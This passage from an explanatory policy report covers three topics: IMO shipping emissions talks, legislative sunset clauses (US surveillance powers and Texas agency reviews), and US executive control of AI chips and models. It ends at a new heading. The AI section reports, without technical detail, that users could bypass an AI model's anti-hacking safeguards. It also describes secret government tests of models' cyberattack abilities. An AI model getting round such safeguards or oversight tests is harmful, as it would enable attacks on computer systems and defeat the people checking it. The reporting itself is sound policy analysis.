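During the session the United States asked for "explicit acceptance" instead, which would have required two-thirds of the parties to confirm their acceptance in writing, as with the failed SOLAS amendments. The US delegation argued that such a divisive and costly proposal needed the slower procedure, and accused supporters of using tacit acceptance to "stifle debate", according to Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules*. Supporters replied that nobody had questioned the procedure until that day. Most of the countries that spoke wanted to keep tacit acceptance, and Brazil's delegate said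 that explicit acceptance "sometimes simply does not work".

The committee never voted on the request. On October 17 Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session for a year, and the motion passed 57 to 49, according to Waterways Journal's *IMO Delays Net Zero Framework Vote* (2025). Adjourning required only a simple majority, while adopting the framework would have required two-thirds.

The American request had a serious argument behind it, although its timing makes it look like a tactic. Governments designed tacit acceptance for technical amendments, but this one would have created an international fund and collected large sums from shipowners. BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) recounts that several states had doubted whether MARPOL could be used for this. IMO's lawyers had advised that it could if the parties decided to do so. BIMCO, a shipowners'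 association, nevertheless wants to keep tacit acceptance, because explicit acceptance would leave companies unsure when, or whether, a rule would apply.

### What happened in 2026

The committee met again from April 27 to May 1, 2026. According to DNV's *IMO MEPC 84*, it adopted stricter limits on air pollution from ships in the North-East Atlantic, which governments had bundled with the framework in 2025 and few disputed. It agreed only to keep seeking consensus on the framework itself. IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, told delegates that "we have to rebuild trust", according to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee "back on track" towards consensus* (2026).

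The special session was due to resume on December 4, 2026, but the committee extended its regular meeting to fill that day, so there was no vote. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reported that several delegations had argued in the working group beforehand that mandatory payments did not belong in that part of MARPOL. The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) blamed "a handful of countries" and noted that most supported the basic design.

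Governments did agree on an outline for a new text, which they will negotiate in April 2027 in place of the old framework. The new rules would enter into force in 2029, two years later than planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the outline replaces the two sets of emissions targets with a single set that would later split, but gives no figures or date for this. The outline also adds a proposal from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq to let a company that misses its target invest in clean shipping projects, and possibly earn a return, instead of paying into the fund. Tonga's delegation warned that the outline was "simply delaying the major fights".

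Dominguez defended the decision not to vote, saying that forcing a vote at the expense of unity could complicate the remaining work on guidelines, certification and enforcement (Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). His concern is reasonable, because IMO has no enforcement power and relies on governments to inspect ships. But waiting for unity lets a determined minority delay a rule indefinitely, which the voting rules exist to prevent.

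Tacit acceptance shortens only the stage after adoption. It worked for the North-East Atlantic limits because governments had already agreed on them. It can make a contested rule harder to adopt, because governments that might otherwise have voted yes and then quietly failed to ratify know that a yes vote will probably bind them. The opponents therefore fought over the vote itself, and then over the procedure. The Montreal Protocol has mostly avoided such fights, partly because its parties use adjustments only for chemicals they have already agreed to control.

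Even without a global measure, the European Union has charged ships that call at its ports for their carbon emissions since 2024. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, said it was disappointed by the latest delay and wants a global measure to replace such regional charges, so that its members do not pay twice.

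## Sunset provisions: US surveillance powers and Texas agencies

A sunset provision ends a law, power or agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Inaction has the opposite result under tacit acceptance, where a shipping rule takes effect if governments do nothing. Congress put sunset dates on two of the most disputed US surveillance powers. It let one lapse in 2020 and the other in June 2026, although the government is still collecting communications under the second. Texas sets an expiry date for most of its state agencies, and a permanent staff reviews each agency before that date.

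### Why put an expiry date on a law

Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that every law should expire after 19 years, because one generation had no right to bind the next. Madison replied that property would lose value whenever the laws behind it were about to expire. Modern sunset provisions owe more to the political scientist Theodore Lowi. In *The End of Liberalism* (1969), he proposed that each agency's founding statute should last only five to ten years, so that Congress would have to reconsider agencies that had grown close to the industries they regulated.

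An expiry date requires a law's supporters to win a vote to keep it in force. Without one, the law stays in force until Congress repeals it, so a minority can protect a bad law by blocking the repeal. The date also forces a review when legislators may know more than they did when they passed the law. Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that this is especially useful for newly recognized risks, where Congress has to act on little information and can expect to have more soon.

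A hasty law is also easier to accept if it is temporary. Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Dick Armey, the Republican majority leader in the House, insisted that some of its new surveillance powers expire, and Congress set 16 sections to expire on December 31, 2005. Frank Fagan and Fırat Bilgel, in *Sunsets and Federal Lawmaking* (2015), studied bills from 2007 and 2008 and found that those with an expiry date were more likely to pass, which is an advantage only if the bills deserved to pass.

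One objection is that legislatures renew temporary laws out of habit. Britain's Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings in 1974, then kept renewing or reenacting it until a permanent law replaced it in 2000. Congress repeatedly extended the fentanyl class ban for years before making it permanent. But the Fed let its easing of the leverage ratio expire on schedule in 2021, despite lobbying by large banks.

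A deadline also gives bargaining power to anyone who can block renewal, including people who want something unrelated. Rebecca Kysar argued in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006) that temporary tax breaks let members of Congress collect campaign contributions from the same companies each time a break comes up for renewal. Companies that must comply with a temporary law also cannot be sure what it will require of them in two years, which was roughly Madison's complaint.

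### Section 215: phone records

Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI seek a court order for "any tangible thing" relevant to a foreign intelligence or terrorism investigation. Before 2001, the FBI could get such orders only for records from four kinds of business, including car rental companies and storage facilities, and needed specific facts linking the person concerned to a foreign power. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which grants the orders, meets in secret and at that time normally heard only from the government.

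The dates below come mainly from Liu (2021), in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*.

| Expiry date | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2005 | Passed two short extensions, then renewed the section to the end of 2009 with changes |
| December 31, 2009 | Extended it by two months |
| February 28, 2010 | Extended it by a year |
| February 28, 2011 | Extended it by three months |
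| May 27, 2011 | Extended it by four years |
| June 1, 2015 | Let it lapse for a day, then narrowed it and renewed it to December 15, 2019 |
| December 15, 2019 | Extended it by three months |
| March 15, 2020 | Let it lapse |

The first renewal looked like a proper review. Congress held many hearings and made 14 of the 16 temporary sections permanent. It kept an expiry date on Section 215 and required the FBI to give facts showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records it sought were relevant to an investigation.

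Legislators did not know, however, that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been collecting Americans' phone records in bulk since late 2001, on the President's authority alone. In May 2006, eleven weeks after the renewal became law, the government persuaded the surveillance court to approve the program under Section 215. Congress had just added the requirement that records be "relevant" as a safeguard, but the government argued that nearly all the call records of certain phone companies met it because terrorists' calls were somewhere among them.

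Congress then extended the section four times between December 2009 and May 2011 without changing it. The government prepared classified papers about the program for members to read, but in 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not share them with the rest of the House. Senator Ron Wyden, who knew about the program but could not legally describe it, warned that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" when they learned how the government interpreted the law.

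They learned in June 2013, when *The Guardian* published documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. Senators from both parties then asked the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch, to investigate. Congress had given the board its present form in 2007, but its chairman, David Medine, took office only days before the first article appeared. The Justice Department's inspector general had audited the use of Section 215, as the 2006 renewal required, but the public versions of those audits left out the bulk program.

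The board published its report in January 2014, and Medine (2014), in *Statement of David Medine*, told Congress that the board knew of no case in which the phone records had changed the outcome of an investigation into a terrorist threat to the country. In seven years, the program had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. The board also concluded that Section 215 did not authorize the program and that Congress had not approved it through the earlier extensions. Two of the five members disagreed with parts of the analysis. The board had seen classified evidence and found no deliberate abuse, so its finding of minimal value is hard to dismiss as hostility to the NSA.

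In May 2015 a federal appeals court agreed that the program was illegal. The House voted 338 to 88 to end it, but Mitch McConnell, the Senate majority leader, wanted to extend Section 215 unchanged. He could have protected a permanent law by never scheduling a vote, but Section 215 was about to expire, so he needed a new law. The Senate missed the deadline and passed the House's bill, the USA FREEDOM Act, a day later, on June 2. The act banned bulk collection and left the records with the phone companies, but the NSA could still request records of calls connected to a particular suspect.

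The expiry date deserves some credit for this, but it had already led to seven extensions or renewals without exposing the program, which came to light through a leak. Congress corrected the mistake two years after the leak and nine years after the surveillance court first approved the program.

The NSA shut down the replacement program in early 2019 after phone companies repeatedly sent records that the agency had no right to receive. The oversight board reported in February 2020 that the program had cost $100 million and had only twice given the FBI information it did not already have.

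This review, unlike earlier ones, arrived before the expiry date, with a few weeks to spare, but other events had more influence on the outcome. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general had found serious errors in applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, and many Republicans had stopped trusting the surveillance court. The House passed a three-year extension without committee markup or floor amendments, according to EFF, a digital rights group. The Senate amended it, Trump threatened a veto, and Section 215 remained expired. This ended a phone program of little proven value, but the FBI also lost its ordinary power to demand business records, even though the Page affair had revealed nothing about that power. Liu notes that investigators can still use the old power in investigations that began before the section expired.

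### Section 702: renewals that also widened the law

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the emails, calls and messages of foreigners abroad with the help of American communications companies. The surveillance court approves the general procedures once a year but does not review each target. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. The agencies also collect whatever Americans write or say to those targets, and the FBI can search this material for an American's communications without a warrant.

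Congress passed Section 702's predecessor, the Protect America Act, in August 2007 for 180 days. It let the act expire the following February and replaced it with Section 702 in July 2008. Section 702 was first due to expire on December 31, 2012. Senator Ron Wyden had asked the intelligence agencies to estimate how many Americans' communications they were collecting, and they said they could not. Congress still renewed the section for five years without changing it.

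By the next expiry date, at the end of 2017, the Snowden documents had made the program public. Congress passed a short extension, then renewed the section in January 2018. The renewal required separate rules for searching the collected data and put some limits on the FBI.

Those limits did not work well. FBI staff made more than 278,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2022, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations*, which draws on court opinions that the government released in 2023. They searched for protesters, journalists, campaign donors and members of Congress. In September 2023, a majority of the oversight board recommended that the FBI get a court's approval before reading the results of such searches.

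Congress needed more time, so it used the annual defense bill to move the expiry date from the end of 2023 to April 19, 2024. A proposal to require warrants failed in the House in a 212–212 tie. The law that Congress passed the next week banned the NSA from collecting messages that merely mention a target, required extra approval for sensitive searches, and required penalties for FBI staff who break the rules. It also widened Section 702, as the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains. Agencies could now collect information about the international drug trade, and the government could demand help from almost any service provider with access to communications equipment.

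House Intelligence Committee Democrats, who support this law, count more than 50 reforms in it. One critic, Brennan Center for Justice lawyer Goitein (2026), told Congress that the government could now compel help from a "dizzying range" of companies. Both descriptions are accurate. An expiry date makes Congress reopen a law, which lets agencies seek more power and their critics seek limits on it.

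The FBI reported 119,383 searches for Americans' communications in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. Much of that drop came before the 2024 law, which largely wrote the FBI's own new approval procedures into statute. The approaching expiry date probably encouraged the FBI to improve its practices, since it needed Congress to vote for renewal. Goitein warns that the FBI has not tracked all its searches, so the true number may be much higher.

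### The 2026 lapse

The 2024 law gave Section 702 only two more years, to April 20, 2026. House leaders failed to pass a five-year renewal and then failed to pass the 18-month renewal that Trump wanted (Michigan Public, 2026), and Congress extended the section to April 30. On April 29 the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. It included harsher criminal penalties for abuse and required the FBI to give written explanations of its searches for Americans, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). The Senate declined to take up the bill, and Congress extended the section again, to June 12.

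Trump then chose Bill Pulte, the housing official who had accused Lisa Cook of mortgage fraud, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Democratic support for renewal collapsed. On June 11 the House rejected an extension to July 2, which needed a two-thirds majority, with 198 votes in favor and 218 against (Deseret News, 2026). Section 702 expired the next day.

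This was bargaining at the deadline over a somewhat related subject, since a legislator might reasonably care who would run the program. But the appointment provided no new evidence about whether the surveillance worked or how often the FBI misused it.

The lapse has not yet stopped the surveillance. Orders in force on the expiry date continue until they run out, and the court reportedly approved a one-year certification in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until March 17, 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent, which would hardly be feasible for 350,000 people.

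Despite the lapse, communications companies must still comply with existing orders and are still protected from lawsuits for doing so, at least until March. This gives them less reason to refuse to cooperate for fear of lawsuits from their customers, which some commentators expected them to do. Yahoo was fighting a surveillance order when the Protect America Act expired in 2008, and the surveillance court ruled that it still had to comply.

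In November 2026 the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA director asked Congress to restore the section. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that some members of both parties want to do so through the annual defense bill, before a new Democratic majority that would probably reform the section takes over. EFF and more than 25 other groups object that this would avoid a proper debate. As of November 18, negotiators had not decided whether the bill would restore the section.

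Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reported the government's claim that more than 60 percent of the President's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. That is good evidence that the program is useful, but it doesn't settle the dispute over warrants, which concerns the FBI's searches of the collected data for information about Americans, not the collection itself. The March court order might help settle it, and the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the government in April to publish the order within 15 days. The order was still secret in early December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

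### Texas: a review before every expiry date

Texas created its Sunset Advisory Commission in 1977. Its members are ten legislators and two members of the public. The commission reviewed more than 150 agencies on a 12-year cycle, and most would close automatically unless the legislature passed a bill to keep them (Texas Sunset Advisory Commission, 2008). An agency under review first writes a self-evaluation. The commission's staff then spend months checking it and interviewing people who deal with the agency, and they publish a report. The commission holds a public hearing and votes on recommendations, which go into a bill. If the legislature passes no bill, the agency usually has a year to wind down.

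The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977, after which Texas abolished 42 agencies and programs and merged or transferred another 54. The commission estimates that it has produced $1.1 billion in savings and added revenue, or $17 for every dollar spent on it since 1985. Few agencies have closed recently, since *The Texas Sunset Review Process* (Mulverhill, 2017) had already counted 38 abolished and 46 consolidated. Most reviewed agencies survive in a changed form, and the commission says lawmakers adopt 80 percent of its recommendations. That figure counts a new complaint form the same as a new governing board, so it may overstate how much the reviews achieve.

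The Texas Residential Construction Commission shows how the sunset system can counter regulatory capture. The legislature created it in 2003 with strong support from homebuilders, and a senior lawyer at Perry Homes, one of the largest, became a commissioner. Homeowners had to go through its inspection process before they could sue a builder over defects. In 2008 the sunset staff concluded that the agency did more harm than good and recommended abolishing it. The sunset commission's members voted instead to keep it with reforms. But the legislature passed no bill to continue the agency in 2009, so it closed the next year. Without an expiry date, the builders could have kept it open just by blocking a repeal.

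Lobbyists have done better when closing the agency was not a realistic option. The Railroad Commission of Texas, despite its name, regulates oil and gas. Its three commissioners are elected and raise much of their campaign money from the industry. Sunset staff recommended limiting those contributions, but reform bills failed in 2011 and 2013. In 2017 the legislature renewed the agency until 2029 without the limits. Legislators could safely ignore the advice because nobody was going to leave Texas without an oil regulator.

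A review does not prevent bargaining at the deadline either. In 2017 Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick held up a routine bill that would have kept the Texas Medical Board and four other licensing boards open. He wanted to force a special session on several issues, including a bill restricting which restrooms transgender people could use. He got the session and the legislature renewed the boards, but the restroom bill failed.

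### Why other states gave up

Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, and 35 other states followed within five years. Richard Kearney found in *Sunset* (1990) that a dozen states had since repealed or suspended theirs. Reviews took a lot of time, especially in states with part-time legislatures and few staff, and they closed few sizable agencies. Colorado's first round abolished three minor bodies and cost far more than it saved.

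Many states began their sunset reviews with the boards that license trades such as barbering, because these seemed easy to close. But license holders, who benefit when a board keeps competitors out, came to defend the boards, while customers who paid slightly more for a haircut stayed away. Robert Behn had predicted this sort of problem in *The False Dawn of the Sunset Laws* (1977). Texas faced the same lobbying, but it had a separate staff that argued for the absent customers in its reports.

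### An expiry date with and without a review

Researchers have not shown that expiry dates generally make laws better. Legislators tend to attach them to laws they already doubt, so a simple comparison with permanent laws would mislead. John Finn's *Sunset Clauses and Democratic Deliberation* (2010) found little sign that expiry dates had made legislators seriously reconsider antiterrorism laws. The history of Section 215 before 2013 fits that conclusion.

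The Texas record and the later history of Section 215 suggest that an expiry date does more when legislators also receive an independent review. The date forces them to vote but gives them no new information. If only the officials who use a power know how it works, legislators will hear mostly the officials' side. Without an expiry date, though, legislators can ignore a review. In January 2014 the oversight board recommended ending bulk collection, but Congress acted only when Section 215 expired 17 months later.

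Texas law ties each agency's review to the vote on renewing it, so the report always arrives before the vote. Congress never did this for surveillance powers. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board chooses what to review and when, and its members have little protection against dismissal by the President, whose agencies they examine. In January 2025, fifteen months before Section 702 was due to expire, Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum.

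## US control of AI chips and models by letter, order and agreement

No federal law requires a company to get permission before it releases an AI model. But on June 12, 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most capable Claude models three days after their release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did this with a private letter, under a law that Congress wrote to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, and lifted the restrictions 18 days later. The White House has also relied on agreements with AI companies. These have no legal force, but the companies have strong reasons to accept them.

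### Why export controls are quick

An export control bars a company from sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad without a license. The law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on products with both civilian and military uses, such as advanced computer chips.

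The department's present powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. One part of the act, codified as *Administrative procedure* (2024), exempts nearly everything done under it from the APA's sections on rulemaking and judicial review. BIS can therefore skip notice and comment without showing good cause, and a company cannot use the APA to argue that a control is arbitrary. The company can still argue that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The President must tell one committee in each house before the export regulations change, but the committees have no vote on the changes.

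There are good reasons to skip a public comment period. It would let foreign buyers stock up before a ban began, and officials may be relying on intelligence they cannot publish. Unlike earlier export control laws, the act has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. The previous law lapsed in 2001, and presidents kept its controls going until 2018 by declaring a national emergency and renewing it every year.

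BIS can act even faster by sending a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it now needs a license for a particular product, customer or country. The company must stop those exports at once, and a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. BIS does not publish the letters. It has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing a broader public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

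### Chips

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that it needed a license to sell its two most powerful chips to China. BIS issued a general rule six weeks later. Nvidia then designed chips for Chinese customers that stayed just within the rule's limits, and BIS took a year to extend the rule to cover them.

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that the H20, its next chip for China, needed a license too, and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion. In July, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, Nvidia announced that the government would grant the licenses. In August Trump confirmed a deal under which Nvidia would give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales, although the 2018 act bars fees for license applications. Officials did not have to publish a rule or explain themselves at any stage, so outsiders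 cannot tell whether they corrected a mistake or gave in to a valuable company.

Public rules on chips have come and gone almost as quickly. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the "AI diffusion" rule as an interim final rule. It capped the number of advanced chips that most countries could buy and largely exempted 18 close allies and partners. It also controlled exports of the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most powerful closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations. Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of the rule.

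On May 13 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", and that it would not enforce the rule in the meantime. The administration promised a "replacement rule" but gave no date or details, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. In November 2026 the department changed its chip controls through another interim final rule.

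The diffusion rule lasted four months, and officials did not have to take public comments before issuing or dropping it. If the rule was a mistake, this let the government correct it quickly. It also means a company planning a data center abroad cannot count on any chip rule outlasting the administration that wrote it.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. Both were very good at finding flaws in software, which is useful for both defending and attacking computer systems. Anthropic had built safeguards into Fable 5 to prevent its misuse for hacking.

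On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn that users could get around the models' safeguards, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, but also develops models of its own. Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and provided no details of the threat.

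Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a license and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so the company turned off both models for everyone, including Americans. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

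Lutnick gave no reasons in the letter. An administration official told Axios that Anthropic had released the model knowing that someone could bypass the safeguards. Another blamed the company's "recklessness", as Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A third called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", in a Politico interview quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, supported the decision and said the problem was serious but should be easy to resolve.

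Anthropic complied but disagreed. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it wrote that the government had described only a narrow way around the safeguards, and only verbally. Anthropic said that the flaws it had seen found this way were minor, and that other companies' public models could find them too. Before the release, it had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government and others, and it told Axios that officials had explicitly approved the launch. It argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so the same standard would stop every company from releasing new models. But it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

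Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling the problem small, and the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute. But if Anthropic's account of the testing is right, officials had weeks to object before the launch, so either their testing missed something important or they changed their minds about how much risk to accept.

After two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick wrote again on June 26, letting Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and to its own foreign employees. Anthropic said the approved organizations were American and ran or defended critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the controls on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

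On June 30 Lutnick announced on X that the controls "are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He said the department had evaluated the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands. He also described two weeks of work to ensure "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). In his June 26 letter he had mentioned Anthropic's promise to work with the government on standards and future releases, but did not describe it.

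### Was it legal?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick relied on. The first was the 2018 act's section on emerging technologies essential to national security. It allows interim controls, including by "informing a person that a license is required", according to the text published by FindLaw. But it applies to technologies that several departments have jointly identified through a process that must include notice and comment. The second was a regulation that lets BIS require a license when it sees an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

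Both grounds look weak for an order this broad. Congress clearly wanted BIS to be able to act before finishing a full regulation, but the section does not explicitly allow it to skip identifying the technology. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, while Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds "without precedent", although it accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some reason to worry about foreign intelligence services.

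It was also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export if they do not receive the software or its source code. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS had none. Since *Loper Bright*, a judge would not have to accept the department's new reading, though judges often defer more to the executive on national security.

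Legion LegalTech, a software company with employees in Canada, sued in Washington and said that each day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive, as Thubron reported in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no judge ruled on the order. The order lasted 18 days, which is long enough to do real damage to a small company but can be too short for a court to decide whether the order was lawful.

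### Congress asks questions

On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what technical tests he had relied on, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem. They also asked who would decide when to restore access, and by what criteria. An agency answers roughly these questions in public when it writes an ordinary rule. The members had learned about the letter from "publicly available accounts" and experts. The requirement to notify congressional committees in advance covers changes to the export regulations but does not mention letters to companies.

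S&P Global (2026) reported on a House hearing in July at which Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that the law did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications, but they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. Asked about Jassy, Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests models, conducts such evaluations.

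Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies rather than pay for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

### The letter under the four tests

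Lutnick sent the letter only about a day after Jassy's call, while the FAA took three days to ground the 737 MAX after a second fatal crash. The comparison slightly favors the letter, because the government had helped test the safeguards before the launch.

Lutnick also reversed himself quickly, in 18 days, while the FDA took 79 to revoke its authorization of hydroxychloroquine. But the FDA published a memo explaining its mistake, whereas nobody outside the talks knows whether Lutnick's letter was a mistake or Anthropic fixed a real danger in time. Nor does anyone know what another developer should do to avoid the same order. The government also took more than two weeks to fully correct one obvious excess, which was that Anthropic's own foreign engineers could not use Mythos 5 until June 26 or Fable 5, whose safeguards were in dispute, until June 30.

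The letter offers little protection against capture. The warning came from the head of Amazon, which had large financial interests in the outcome, though its investment in Anthropic gave it reasons both to protect the company and to worry about its mistakes. The administration was also already in a court fight with Anthropic over the Defense Department's decision in February to label the company a "supply chain risk". Dean Ball, another former Trump adviser on AI, called the order "baffling" because the administration had been willing to loosen other export controls, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

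None of this proves retaliation. Lutnick lifted the controls within weeks, and the government also asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, to delay its next model. But Lutnick could have used the same procedure to punish a company, because it did not require published evidence, a second department's agreement or a common standard for all developers.

The public knew Lutnick was responsible because he signed the letter, and the elected President can dismiss him at any time. But voters and legislators had to judge the decision without seeing his reasons, and they knew the letter's wording only because reporters obtained copies.

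### An order that requires nothing of companies

Ten days before the letter, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order was largely a response to Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model was unusually capable at hacking. It gave several agencies 60 days to set up two things.

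The first was a classified set of tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The second was a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other partners, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it early. Those partners are meant to include operators of critical infrastructure, so that the operators can repair their systems before attackers get similar tools.

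Trump made none of this compulsory, and the order states that its section on frontier models does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, a note to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, says that the government has no veto and that developers still decide when to release their models.

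The NSA can change its tests whenever models improve, without a rulemaking or a vote. The tests also measure what a model can do, which is closer to what matters than the computing power used to train it. A fixed compute threshold can go out of date because developers have been finding ways to train more capable models with less computing power. But the tests are secret. A small developer can work out whether it has used 10^26 operations, but it has to ask the government whether its model is covered, and outsiders cannot check whether the NSA applies the same standard to every company.

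The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out other gaps. The order provides no new money, and the scheme could miss dangerous models if a major developer declines to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the problems. The scheme also mainly covers cybersecurity, although models can pose other dangers.

Commentators disagreed about what was wrong with the order. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order had the parts of a workable system but should have made them mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, worried more about the executive's broad discretion and its attempt to avoid ordinary rulemaking. Heath's concern proved more urgent four days after his article appeared, when Lutnick showed that the government could stop a release without using any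 of the order's mechanisms.

### Who gets new models

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone on June 26, but it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the government had requested it. OpenAI described the limited release as a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. On July 8, 12 days after the planned release, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

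Later that month, CNBC reported that the White House was deciding which organizations could get early access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies had previously chosen these organizations themselves, through programs called Project Glasswing at Anthropic and Daybreak at OpenAI. Now the government had to approve their lists (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The White House said participation was voluntary. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, so its report is weaker evidence than OpenAI's announcement, but the two accounts are consistent.

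Kessler's testimony at the July hearing suggests why companies agree. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process. Companies that saw Anthropic lose its main product overnight are unlikely to refuse a government request.

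The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a group that campaigns against abuses of executive power, sued for information about it (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*), and a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for it to be published. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan 2026), only big companies had read the rules, and officials had largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models it covered or whether companies were allowed to share covered models with foreign governments.

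### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

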